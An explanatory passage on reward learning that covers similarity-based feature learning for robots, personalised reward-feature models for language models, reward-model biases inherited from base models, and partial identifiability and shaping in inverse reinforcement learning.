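Feature traces require a person to pick out one feature at a time. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) use less explicit input. The robot shows three trajectories, and the person picks the two most alike. For example, carrying a cup low around the left side of a laptop may look very different on a screen from carrying it low around the right side. A person who cares about the laptop and the table will still pair those two paths and leave out one that goes high over the keyboard.

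A network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers. Let d(A, B) be the squared distance between the lists for A and B. If the person pairs A with B and leaves out C, the penalty is

max(d(A,B) − d(A,C) + m, 0) + max(d(B,A) − d(B,C) + m, 0),

where m is a margin. With m = 1, d(A,B) = 1 and both distances to C equal to 1.5, each term is 0.5. Training pulls A and B together and pushes C away until C is at least one unit further off. The robot can then learn a reward from ordinary preferences, with this list as its input.

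Opposite preferences can depend on the same features. Someone may want a full mug far from the laptop in the morning, but an almost empty one close to it later, to keep the rest of the table clear. Preferences collected in the morning would teach only the first reward, whereas similarity judgements are meant to hold for both.

Bobu and colleagues tested this on a small grid and on a simulated arm with 2,037 input numbers per trajectory. A simulated person answered every question using four known features. With 1,000 similarity questions, the method recovered those features and predicted new preferences better than the alternatives in both settings. With only 100 questions on the arm, the version without other pretraining predicted preferences no better than chance. Unexpectedly, networks that had learned their features from preferences often did worse than networks with random, untrained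 features. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the preference-trained networks had learned features that only correlated with the preferences in the training data, and that wrong features are a worse starting point than untrained ones.

The effect was much smaller with real people. Ten participants each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions about two features, the table and the laptop. The resulting network predicted the true features about twice as well as an untrained one and also predicted the participants' preferences better (p = 0.025). It worked about as well for a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training, so a group could share the effort of teaching it. But some participants found it hard to decide which trajectories were alike when both features changed, and their preferences may still influence such decisions.

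### Selecting from polynomials

Baimukashev and colleagues' polynomial method also chooses the features before the weights, but it needs only the demonstrations from people. Its first version uses every state variable and every product of two state variables, including squares, as candidate features. With 17 state variables, that makes 17 + 153 = 170 candidates.

The method chooses among candidate features by working backward from trajectory probabilities. Under the maximum-entropy formula, the logarithm of a trajectory's probability equals its reward minus a constant, so a feature that affects the reward should tend to vary with that logarithm. The algorithm estimates each demonstrated trajectory's probability from how densely the demonstrations cover its states. It scores each candidate separately by how strongly it is statistically related to these estimates, keeps the best ones and learns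 their weights with maximum-entropy IRL. Scoring one candidate at a time is fast, but it can miss a feature that is informative only in combination with another.

Baimukashev and colleagues compared the selected features with others on three simulated control problems. The scores are average true returns, and higher is better.

| Task | Hand-picked features | All candidates | Selected features | Policy trained on the true reward |
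|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum | −214 | −221 | −217 | −157 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 93 | 115 | 455 | 500 |
| Raise a two-link arm | −500 | −132 | −135 | −74 |

The researchers refined their hand-picked features by trial and error, but these features worked on only one task. Using every candidate feature failed on the cart task, which the researchers attribute to noise or spurious correlations.

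Later that year Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, added products of three variables and moved on to four simulated walking and running robots. The method needed 10 to 20 weights per reward, against 609 in the neural networks of two adversarial methods, and its policies earned more true reward on all four robots. They print the whole reward for one running robot, which includes 1.59·s₈, where s₈ is forward speed, and −1.24·s₉², which penalises spinning. When they doubled the weight on forward speed, the robot's average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17, and when they halved it, the speed fell to 0.09, though speeds varied widely within each setting. Such an edit would be hard to make in a network with hundreds of weights.

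A person can read a formula without understanding it. For example, the same reward includes the term 1.03·s₁₀²·s₅, which the paper doesn't interpret. The demonstrations in both studies came from trained policies, not people.

A fixed family of formulas also limits what the robot can learn. Squared distance from the laptop is a polynomial in the positions of the cup and the laptop, so the method could select it. But a reward for squared distance never stops growing, so the robot would keep moving the cup away even after the laptop was safe. The feature that people taught with traces levels off at 30 centimetres, which no polynomial does. Language models are less limited in the features they can propose. When they write reward code, as in the systems described earlier, they choose the terms as well as the weights, and people can read the code.

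### What the two-stage approach assumes

Teaching features first makes sense if people know what matters, can show it in order, and care about the features in some simple combination.

Someone who has just pushed a cup away from a laptop probably knows what was wrong, but may teach the robot too narrow a feature. If they teach closeness to the laptop when they care about anything that coffee would ruin, the robot will carry the next cup over a phone. Similarity questions don't require a person to name the feature, but they can't reveal a concern about phones if no phone appears in the trajectories. None of the user studies tested whether people can identify the right feature themselves, because the researchers told participants which features to consider.

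Closeness is easy to demonstrate from high to low, because moving the arm away reduces it steadily. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of a feature that people might not know how to teach. A person's comfort near the robot could depend on how fast the arm moves and whether they see it coming, and leading the arm slowly by hand shows neither. Strict limits are awkward to teach because they have no gradual decline to trace. If the cup must never cross the edge of the table, for example, the feature jumps from one value to another at the edge.

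A weighted sum of closeness and fullness cannot express the rule that a mug should stay far from the laptop when full and close to it when empty. Moving closer changes the reward by the same amount whether the mug is full or empty, but the rule needs a negative weight on closeness for a full mug and a positive weight for an empty one. A small network on top of the features can express the rule, and so can a weighted sum if somebody teaches "close to the laptop with a full mug" as a separate feature. Either way, somebody first has to realise that the robot's input must include how full the mug is.

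## Learned features in language-model reward models

Unlike the robot with the mug, a reward model for text rarely lacks an input it needs, because it receives the whole question and the whole answer. Developers make one by taking a language model, a network already trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and converting it to score answers.

### From predicting words to scoring answers

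A language model processes text in layers, and the last layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden vector. To predict what comes next, the model multiplies this vector by a large table of weights, which gives one score for every token in its vocabulary. To build a reward model, developers replace the table with a single list of weights w, known as the scalar head. The network reads a question x followed by an answer y, and the hidden vector of the last token, φ(x,y), serves as the list of features:

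r(x,y) = w·φ(x,y).

This is the same weighted sum as in the park example, but with learned features. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) built such a model from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small open language model that Google released in 2024. Its φ had 1,024 unnamed entries. Training doesn't require names, but researchers can look for them afterwards, for instance with sparse autoencoders.

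Training on preferences changes both w and the features. Suppose a person prefers answer A to answer B, and the model gave that choice a probability of P. A training step moves w in the direction (1 − P)(φ_A − φ_B), so entries that were higher for A gain weight. It also pushes φ_A in the direction (1 − P)w and φ_B in the opposite direction, and backpropagation computes how to change the inner layers to produce that shift. If half the raters like jokes and the other half dislike them, jokes hardly affect the average choice, so w gives them almost no weight. Because the push on the features is always along w, training then does little to make the final vector represent jokes.

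### One set of features, many people

Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a subjective question where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the more popular answer leaves the same 49% dissatisfied, while choosing at random in proportion to popularity leaves everybody dissatisfied about half the time. A single Bradley-Terry reward fitted to these preferences would put the answers only ln(51/49) = 0.04 apart, as if everyone were nearly indifferent.

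Their alternative, the reward-feature model, gives each person h a separate list of weights but uses the same features for everybody:

r_h(x,y) = φ(x,y)·w_h.

Suppose two features measure how concise and how formal an answer is. Answer A has the values (1, −1) and answer B has (−1, 1). Ana's weights are (2, 1), so A is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to her and B is worth −1. Ben's weights are (1, 2), so A is worth −1 to him and B is worth 1. Ana prefers A and Ben prefers B, but the same network can compute the features for both people.

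Training has two stages. The first adjusts the network and all the raters' weights together to fit a large set of comparisons, each labelled with an anonymous rater number. The second keeps the features fixed and adjusts only w_h to fit a few comparisons from a new person, which is ordinary logistic regression and has no false optima. The robots that learned from feature traces also kept features and weights separate, but people deliberately taught them the features, whereas here the features are learned from the same comparisons as the raters' weights.

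The model needs enough features to represent how people differ, but with too many it can turn into a separate reward model for each rater and stop learning what the raters have in common.

### Many raters or many comparisons each

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between a model's average error on its training data and its average error over everybody it is meant for. The data come from m raters who each make n comparisons. Some of the variation in error is between one person's comparisons (call it V₁), and some is between people (V₂). The variance of the average training error is then

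(V₁/n + V₂) / m,

and for large m the bound shrinks roughly with the square root of this quantity. More comparisons from the same raters reduce only V₁/n. Even with unlimited comparisons from ten raters, the model could still be wrong about everyone else.

If V₁ and V₂ are both 0.04 and the budget covers 1,000 comparisons, ten raters making 100 comparisons each give a variance of (0.0004 + 0.04)/10 = 0.00404. A thousand raters making one comparison each give 0.08/1,000 = 0.00008, about one-fiftieth as much. The bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a newly sampled rater.

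That advice has two limits. The raters must be a random sample of the people the model will serve, because adding more raters doesn't correct for sampling the wrong population. A single comparison is hardly enough to estimate one person's weights. When Barreto and colleagues extend the bound to the second stage, they assume that each person supplies extra comparisons for it.

### How well the shared features work

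To test the model, the researchers simulated raters with known preferences. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs and its share of words that are synonyms of words in the question. This allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different raters, each of whom always chose the answer with the higher total score. The reward-feature model was not given the 13 formulas. It learned 32 features of its own from about 60,000 pairs of answers judged by 60 simulated raters, and was then tested on predicting the choices of 500 new raters after ten comparisons from each.

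| Model | What it fits for a new person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everybody | Nothing | 62.6% |
| The same reward model with a new scalar head | 1,024 weights | 62.9% |
| Three-layer network on a frozen language model | The network and the person's weights | 55.4% |
| Five-layer network on a frozen language model | The network and the person's weights | 52.4% |
| Reward-feature model | 32 weights | 70.5% |

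With a single comparison, the reward-feature model reached 54.8%, barely better than guessing. It reached 76.6% with 30 comparisons and 79.0% with 90, though the 30-comparison figure varied a good deal between runs.

Barreto and colleagues conclude from the second row that features learned without distinguishing between raters can't capture how people differ. That fits the way training pushes features only along w. But ten comparisons had to determine 1,024 weights in one case and 32 in the other, so the number of weights may explain some of the difference in results.

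Accuracy also rose with the number of raters, as the theory predicts. But each rater contributed about the same number of examples, so the total amount of training grew too. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether accuracy improves when a fixed number of examples is split among more raters.

The researchers also gave two large language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, ten of a person's choices and had them predict the next one. Both did no better than chance, probably because they applied their own standard for a good answer. For a simulated user who chose by helpfulness alone, Gemini predicted 63.4% of choices correctly with no examples and 62.0% with ten. Newer models may make better use of such examples.

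These simulated people suit the model unusually well because their true rewards are weighted sums of common features and they never make mistakes. In a second test, existing reward models stood in for people, eight on one dataset and ten on another, and each served in turn as the newcomer. The reward-feature model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. The stand-ins had learned from human judgements, but each represents an average over many people, and the researchers removed the examples on which the stand-ins largely agreed.

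### Features from comparisons and features from a prompt

At about the same time, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, proposed the same formula and focused on making it easier to train. Their algorithm also selects the next pair of answers to show a new user, using the pair whose outcome it predicts with the least confidence. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random.

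In a test with real people, 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons to set their weights. In another 15, they chose between GPT-4o's normal answer and a version adjusted to those weights, and preferred the adjusted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The features had come entirely from simulated users, so they carried over at least partly to human tastes. Real data for the first stage are scarce because the method needs pairs that several people have judged, and most datasets don't include them.

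In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) named every feature before fitting any weights. They gave GPT-4o about 100 questions with several possible answers each, but not anyone's choices, and asked it for 20 features that distinguish the answers, such as how much humour or playfulness an explanation contains. A small language model then rates each answer on each feature from 1 to 5. The feature value is the average rating weighted by the model's probabilities, so a probability of 0.4 for a rating of 3 and 0.6 for a rating of 4 gives 3.6. This leaves only 20 weights to learn for each person.

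An ordinary reward model, trained separately for each user on 50 or 64 questions, nearly memorised them and did worse on new ones. With Phi-4-Mini as the rating model, the named features predicted 69.4% of choices in a role-playing game, compared with 63.9% for the best ordinary reward model, and 75.3% of preferred explanations, compared with 72.0%. With Llama 3.2 3B as the rating model, the two approaches predicted explanation preferences almost equally well (71.0% and 70.9%), so the quality of the features depends on the rating model.

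The set-up also favours named features. GPT-4o wrote the answers, made the simulated users' choices and proposed the features, so it may have used the same distinctions each time. Real people might care about something GPT-4o would not list.

Thonet and colleagues argue that named features make personalisation more transparent, because a company could show users what influences the assistant and let them switch a feature off. However, a small neural network still computes each feature's value, so a user who switches off humour switches off whatever that network rates as humour.

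### Whether a learned dimension is a criterion

Barreto and colleagues make a similar claim about unnamed features. They write that each dimension of φ can be interpreted as a criterion people use to express their preferences, and each weight as how much a person values that criterion. If so, a reward-feature model would offer much of what a hand-written list offers without anyone having to write one.

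The formula doesn't support this. Take the two features from before, conciseness c and formality f, and replace them with c + f and c − f. Ana's weights change from (2, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), and her reward for any answer remains the same, because

1.5(c + f) + 0.5(c − f) = 2c + f.

Ben's weights become (1.5, −0.5), and his rewards don't change either. Both pairs of features give the same predictions for every person, so no amount of preference data can distinguish between the pairs. But neither person uses "concise plus formal" as a criterion.

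More generally, Shenfeld and colleagues point out that mixing the features with any invertible matrix leaves the rewards unchanged if its inverse mixes the weights. They penalise large weights to stabilise training, which stops the weights from growing while the features shrink to match, but doesn't stop a rotation. For example, if both new features are also divided by √2, Ana's new weights are 2.12 and 0.71. Their squares add up to 5, as do the squares of her original weights, 2 and 1, so the penalty is the same.

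The accuracy figures also can't show whether the learned features match people's tastes, since every such mixture would give the same accuracy. The main experiment used 32 learned features for people with 13 tastes, so the features and tastes couldn't match one to one.

Shenfeld and colleagues tried to name what their network had learned from simulated users with seven pairs of opposite tastes, such as long or short answers. They found the directions along which the learned features varied most, collected the answers at both ends of each direction, and asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to describe the contrast. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resembled the original tastes, and others did not. The method works around the mixing problem by choosing directions according to how much the answers in one dataset vary. A different set of answers could therefore produce different directions.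 A label that fits the extremes may also describe the middle of the range badly.

Learned features can therefore contain the distinctions people make without having one dimension for each. Researchers can safely compare the total reward for a person, or the difference between two people's rewards for the same answer. Reading a single weight as "how much Ana values formality" requires separate evidence that its dimension measures formality.

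### Scoring every one-word answer

If single features have no reliable meaning, researchers can examine the scores instead. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. This produced a complete ranking of about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

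The paper tested ten open reward models that ranked highly on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, all built on language models from 2024. Their token rankings differed widely. One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model ranked versions of "love" at or near the top, while the Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first. At the bottom, the Gemma-based model had mostly slurs, profanities and words for violence, while the Llama-based model had mostly fragments of computer code. The paper suggests that these are traces of training for harmlessness in the first case and helpfulness in the second, but the preference data alone can't explain the difference because both models were trained on the same data.

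Christian and colleagues then compared the models with people. On the website EloEverything, visitors choose which of two things they rank higher, and 12,515 of them had made 1.8 million choices. The researchers used the models to score more than 7,000 items from the site, and used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the rankings agreed. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.55 between pairs of models and 0.29 between a model and the visitors. "Unconditional love" came first for five models and "Sports bra" for another. The visitors' favourite, "Universe", had an average rank of 320 among the models.

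Visitors to a website aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures, so moderate agreement between their rankings and the models' doesn't prove the models wrong. It is harder to excuse the difference for "Black people", which the visitors ranked about 203rd and the models ranked 6,591st on average. Other terms for minority groups were among the lowest-scoring tokens in the first test. The researchers think the models learned to give such terms lower scores wherever they occur because the terms appear mostly in unsafe or rejected examples in the training data.

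The search also showed that "best" and "worst" are not exact opposites for these models. Some tokens scored well as answers to both questions, including "depends" and "impossible", and many scored badly on both. In most of the models, common words scored higher than rare ones. Part of that effect is due to positive words being more common, but it persisted in several models after the researchers allowed for this. Preference training isn't supposed to reward a word for being common, whereas a language model has to learn exactly that in order to predict text. (Preferences for long answers or a particular style are a separate problem.)

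This suggested that reward models inherit some tendencies from the language models they start as, but the statistical evidence was weak. Models with the same base had more similar rankings, yet the base model's contribution was not significant at the usual threshold once the analysis included leaderboard position.

### Values inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested the idea more directly. It used psychology's distinction between agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friends"). Experts had already sorted words into these two groups. The researchers gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared how the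 models ranked 263 words.

When the question was positive, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the question was negative, the pattern reversed. The averages differed by about two-fifths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), which psychologists call a medium effect, so the two groups still overlapped a lot.

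Llama-based models favor agency words only relative to Gemma-based models. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 2.33 agency words and 3.67 communion words.

The same pattern was present before any reward training. In the probabilities the models give to these words as answers, Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency words higher and Gemma 2 2B ranked communion words higher. This was true of both the chat versions and the original pretrained versions.

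They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. Fine-tuning a language model on a reward makes each answer more or less probable according to its exponentiated reward, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as the reward that would turn one into the other. The raw ratio exaggerates tokens that neither model would ever use, so they weighted it by the average probability:

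score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. Suppose p is 0.1 and q is 0.6 for one word. The score is 0.35 × 1.79 = 0.63. A junk token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a much larger log ratio, 6.9, but a score of almost zero.

"Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap tended to widen with size, so using a larger model from the same family would not close it.

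### How much preference data reduces the gap

The ten public reward models had different developers and training data, which could account for some of the differences. So the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and comparisons for both. One dataset, Skywork, had about 77,000 comparisons. They also drew samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the exhaustive search on the saved copies.

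On Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four copies as the Gemma-based model began to score agency words higher and the Llama-based model began to score communion words higher. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but the gap remained. Across all the runs, the choice of dataset made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the gap substantially.

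That number doesn't hold for every model. Reward models based on Qwen, a third family of language models, favoured communion even more than Gemma-based ones, and 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between them and either of the other two families. Two public models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developer had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and this may also preserve its leanings.

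The training method may also have affected the results of the researchers' own runs. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Updating every weight might remove more of the base model's influence, or require less data to remove it. The experiments don't show how the values get from the language model into the reward. One plausible explanation is that few comparisons between chat answers bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so little in the data pushes the network to change its initial ranking.

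### What one-word answers cannot show

Neither ranking is correct, since no fact determines how much a good answer should favour independence over friendship. The controlled runs show that the base model determined part of the reward that people's judgements were supposed to determine. A developer who picks a base model for speed or cost is also picking that part of the reward, probably without knowing what it is.

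It is less clear how much this affects an assistant. Reward models are trained on full answers, often several paragraphs long, and a single word or a fragment of code is unlike the inputs they were trained to score. In a long answer about whether to leave a job, accuracy, tone and detail also affect the reward, so a slight preference for words of agency might not change which answer scores higher, but it could also add up over thousands of training steps.

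The 2025 study began to examine longer answers, using an algorithm that swaps tokens one at a time to raise or lower the score. On one Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring short strings still contained "LOVE" and "LIFE", and the lowest-scoring were again code fragments and terms for identity groups. But the search covers only a tiny part of the possible strings, and many of those it found were ungrammatical, so an assistant would be unlikely to write them. Christian and colleagues infer an effect on assistants from the words that score highest. A direct test would train two assistants that differ only in the base model used to build their reward model, then compare their ordinary answers.

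## What demonstrations and preferences leave undetermined

Enough preference data can narrow the gap between reward models built on different base models. Other gaps remain however much data people supply, because several different rewards fit even unlimited data equally well. Statisticians call this partial identifiability. For example, observing 20,000 walks through a park instead of twenty gives a more precise estimate of how much people dislike stepping on grass, but no number of walks can distinguish two rewards that lead to the same predictions about every possible walk.

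*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of each common type. It describes these rewards by listing the changes one could make to the true reward without changing the data.

### Changes that leave the best behaviour alone

The simplest such change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number, such as doubling both weights in the park.

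Potential shaping is harder to spot. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for states where the episode ends. Then change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains a state's potential when it enters the state and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole episode, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every route. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

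Suppose the robot starts at the park gate, which has a reward of 0, and γ is 1. Turning left takes it over eight dirt squares at −1 each, and turning right takes it over four grass squares at −3 each. If we give the first dirt square a potential of 5 and every other square 0, the reward for turning left at the gate rises from 0 to 5, and the reward on the first dirt square falls from −1 to −6. The left route still has a return of 5 − 6 − 7 = −8, and the right route still has −12. But someone who read the new rewards would conclude that the designer likes left turns and strongly dislikes the first dirt square.

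If the outcome of an action is uncertain, only the average reward over the possible outcomes affects the action's value. The reward can therefore also be divided differently among those outcomes without changing behaviour, as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. If a step is equally likely to end on dry ground or in a puddle, rewards of 0 and −4 lead to the same behaviour as −2 and −2, or +10 and −14.

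### How much each type of data settles

The table gives the main results for unlimited data from people who behave exactly as the learning method assumes. In the table, a noisy expert follows the maximum-entropy model or the similar Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the value of the action, and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
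|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a noisy expert | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states; rewards for moves the agent can never get to make |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible moves |
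| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Always the scale, and in some environments everything but the order of the rewards and which of them are zero; also rewards for impossible moves |

A judge who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than a perfect one. A perfect judge always chooses the better option, whether its reward is higher by 1 or by 4. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry formula chooses it 73% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second, so we can infer the size of the difference from how often the judge chooses each option. Skalse and colleagues point out that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people err in some other pattern, the inferred differences will be wrong.

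Comparisons of fragments constrain the reward so tightly because people can compare a single move with doing nothing. Developers of chat assistants usually ask people to compare two answers to the same question instead. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to that question would leave all those comparisons unchanged, so this data doesn't make the scores of answers to different questions comparable.

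Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent stays in the environment where it learned. Skalse and colleagues show that nearly all the data types they examined are enough to find an optimal policy there. Error-free comparisons are the exception, because they only rank outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 1.5. The learned rewards rank the outcomes correctly, but they mislead an agent choosing between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the worst and best. The toss has an average true reward of 1.5, so the agent should take it. Its average learned reward is only 0.75, so the agent declines it.

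### Features that agree throughout the data

In practice, people never demonstrate or compare everything. An expert who always takes the best route shows almost nothing about the rewards in places that route avoids. Those rewards could have nearly any value, as long as they don't make going there better than taking the expert's route.

Preferences have gaps in coverage too. Suppose a reward model scores answers by two features, with φ₁ measuring how correct an answer is and φ₂ how confident it sounds. People care only about correctness, so the true weights are (1, 0). But in the training data, the two features happen to be equal for every answer. An answer with values (3, 3) has a reward of 3(w₁ + w₂), and every other answer's reward also depends only on w₁ + w₂. The data can show that this sum is 1, but not what each weight is.

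When several sets of weights fit the data equally well, the result often depends on regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The weights (1, 0) have a penalty of 1² + 0² = 1, while (0.5, 0.5) have a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Training settles on (0.5, 0.5) because that is the lowest penalty possible for weights that sum to 1.

Then two new answers arrive. A is correct but hesitant, with the values (1, 0), and B is wrong but very confident, with (0, 1.5).

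| | True reward, weights (1, 0) | Learned reward, weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B = (0, 1.5) | 0 | 0.75 |

The true reward ranks A first and the learned reward ranks B first. Any division that gives correctness less than 60% of the weight would put B first, so regularisation is not really the cause. A million more answers of the old type would not help, and the model would still predict held-out comparisons of that type as well as the true reward does. A comparison in which the features differ would help, but somebody has to know to ask for it. An engineer with two hand-specified features can print both columns and notice that they are identical, but with learned features there may be no column labelled "confidence" to look at.

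Flexible networks also enlarge the set of rewards that fit. With two fixed features, the candidates lie on a single line, w₁ + w₂ = 1. A network that reads the whole answer could use length, politeness or combinations that nobody has thought of, and every function that matches the true reward on the training answers is a candidate. In the park, a weighted sum with one feature for grass must give every grass square the same reward, so walks around one lawn determine the value of all lawns. A network that reads camera images can give each lawn a different value, so the data don't determine the value of a lawn that nobody has walked near. That value depends instead on the network's structure, its starting weights and the regularisation.

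A smaller set of candidate rewards helps only if the true reward is among them. Alice's dirt and grass features left very little ambiguity, but no reward built on them could single out lava.

### When equivalent rewards stop being equivalent

Candidate rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping lead to the same best behaviour, so it doesn't matter which one the algorithm returns as long as the environment stays the same. That is a fairly safe assumption for a language model writing a single answer, because adding a word to a text always has the same effect. But a robot may learn in a simulator and then work in a kitchen, or wear out a motor, and the choice of reward may then change what it does.

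Suppose the gardeners re-lay the paths, so that turning left at the gate now leads to the lawn and turning right leads to the dirt. The true reward depends only on the squares, so the right route is now better, scoring −8 against −12 for the left. The shaped reward still adds 5 for turning left, but the left route no longer crosses the dirt square where the shaped reward subtracts 5. The left route therefore scores 5 − 12 = −7, and the right route scores 0 − 6 − 7 = −13. A robot trained on the shaped reward drives across the lawn, although the two rewards were equivalent in the old park.

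Redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes, while keeping the average the same, can reverse the best action when the environment changes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and it slips in the same way in the other directions. One reward might give 1 for any of those three moves. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. With matching penalties for moves to the left, the two rewards are indistinguishable on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the robot goes exactly where it steers, the first reward sends it right and the second sends it left.

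Skalse and colleagues prove a general result about the states and actions whose possible outcomes change between training and use. For any average rewards assigned to them, some reward function has exactly those averages in the new environment and still agrees perfectly with the true reward in the old one. If the outcomes change in most states, the data guarantee nothing about behaviour in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, so one possible remedy is to restrict what the learned reward may depend on.

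### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Five years earlier, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had built a method around that kind of restriction. It trains one network, g, to represent the reward and a second, h, to absorb the shaping:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The h terms have exactly the form of potential shaping. Because g takes only the current state as input, it cannot represent a bonus for turning left.

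Training works as a contest. The robot acts with its current policy π, and a classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the robot's. Its estimate that a step came from the expert is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)).

If exp(f) is 0.6 and the robot takes that action with probability 0.2, D is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The robot's reward for the step is log D − log(1 − D), which here is log 3 = 1.10, so its policy shifts towards actions that it takes less often than the expert does. The two updates alternate until the classifier can do no better than chance (0.5). The researchers then keep g, discard h and train a new policy on g in the new environment.

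Fu and colleagues prove that, with perfect training, g equals the true reward plus a constant if three conditions hold. First, the true reward must depend only on the state, which rules out a penalty for motor effort. Second, taking the same action in the same state must always lead to the same next state. Third, the environment must satisfy a condition they call decomposability. Two states are linked if the agent can reach each of them in one step from the same state, and chains of these links must connect all the states.

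A robot that has to move one square up, down, left or right at every step on a chessboard breaks the last assumption. From a black square it can reach only white ones, and from a white square only black ones, so no chain connects the colours. Add 1 to the reward of every black square and subtract 1 from every white one. With no discounting, all routes between the same two squares gain the same total, so the demonstrations fit as well as before. Now put this reward into a robot that can stand still. It may simply park on a black square and collect an extra 1 at every step. (If the training robot had been able to stand still, the colours would have been linked and the ambiguity would have disappeared.)

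Fu and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts trained on a known reward. In random environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward and transferred perfectly to new dynamics. When the reward could also depend on the action, the method learned a shaped reward and did only slightly better than random behaviour under the new dynamics. In a maze whose walls moved between training and testing, the state-only version was the only one that consistently reached the goal.

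In the hardest test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run and then had its two front legs shrunk and disabled. With the state-only reward, it learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130 on average. A policy copied from the expert scored −59, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 316. The learned reward therefore still encouraged forward movement, but it worked much less well than the true reward. Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the robot stays the same. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, the unrestricted version scored 1,840, slightly above the expert, and the state-only version scored 892.

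Later researchers had less success with transfer, and some blamed the decomposability assumption. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) defend the method in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They replace decomposability with a condition on P, the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the best policy. The condition is that P − I, where I is the identity matrix, has rank exactly one less than the number of states. They show that large random matrices almost always satisfy this, and they attribute the poor results to the algorithms that train the policy. Changing those algorithms improved transfer in their experiments.

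That part may well be right, but the new condition doesn't seem to be enough. A chessboard robot satisfies the condition if its policy eventually takes it from any square to any other, yet the extra +1 and −1 are still undetectable. Random matrices are also an odd model of a robot, since they let it jump from any state to any other.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

To measure how far a learned reward is from the true one, researchers need a metric that ignores differences that don't affect behaviour. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work. Multiplying a reward by 100 makes the difference huge but leaves behaviour unchanged, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for going right are nearly equal but lead to opposite behaviour.

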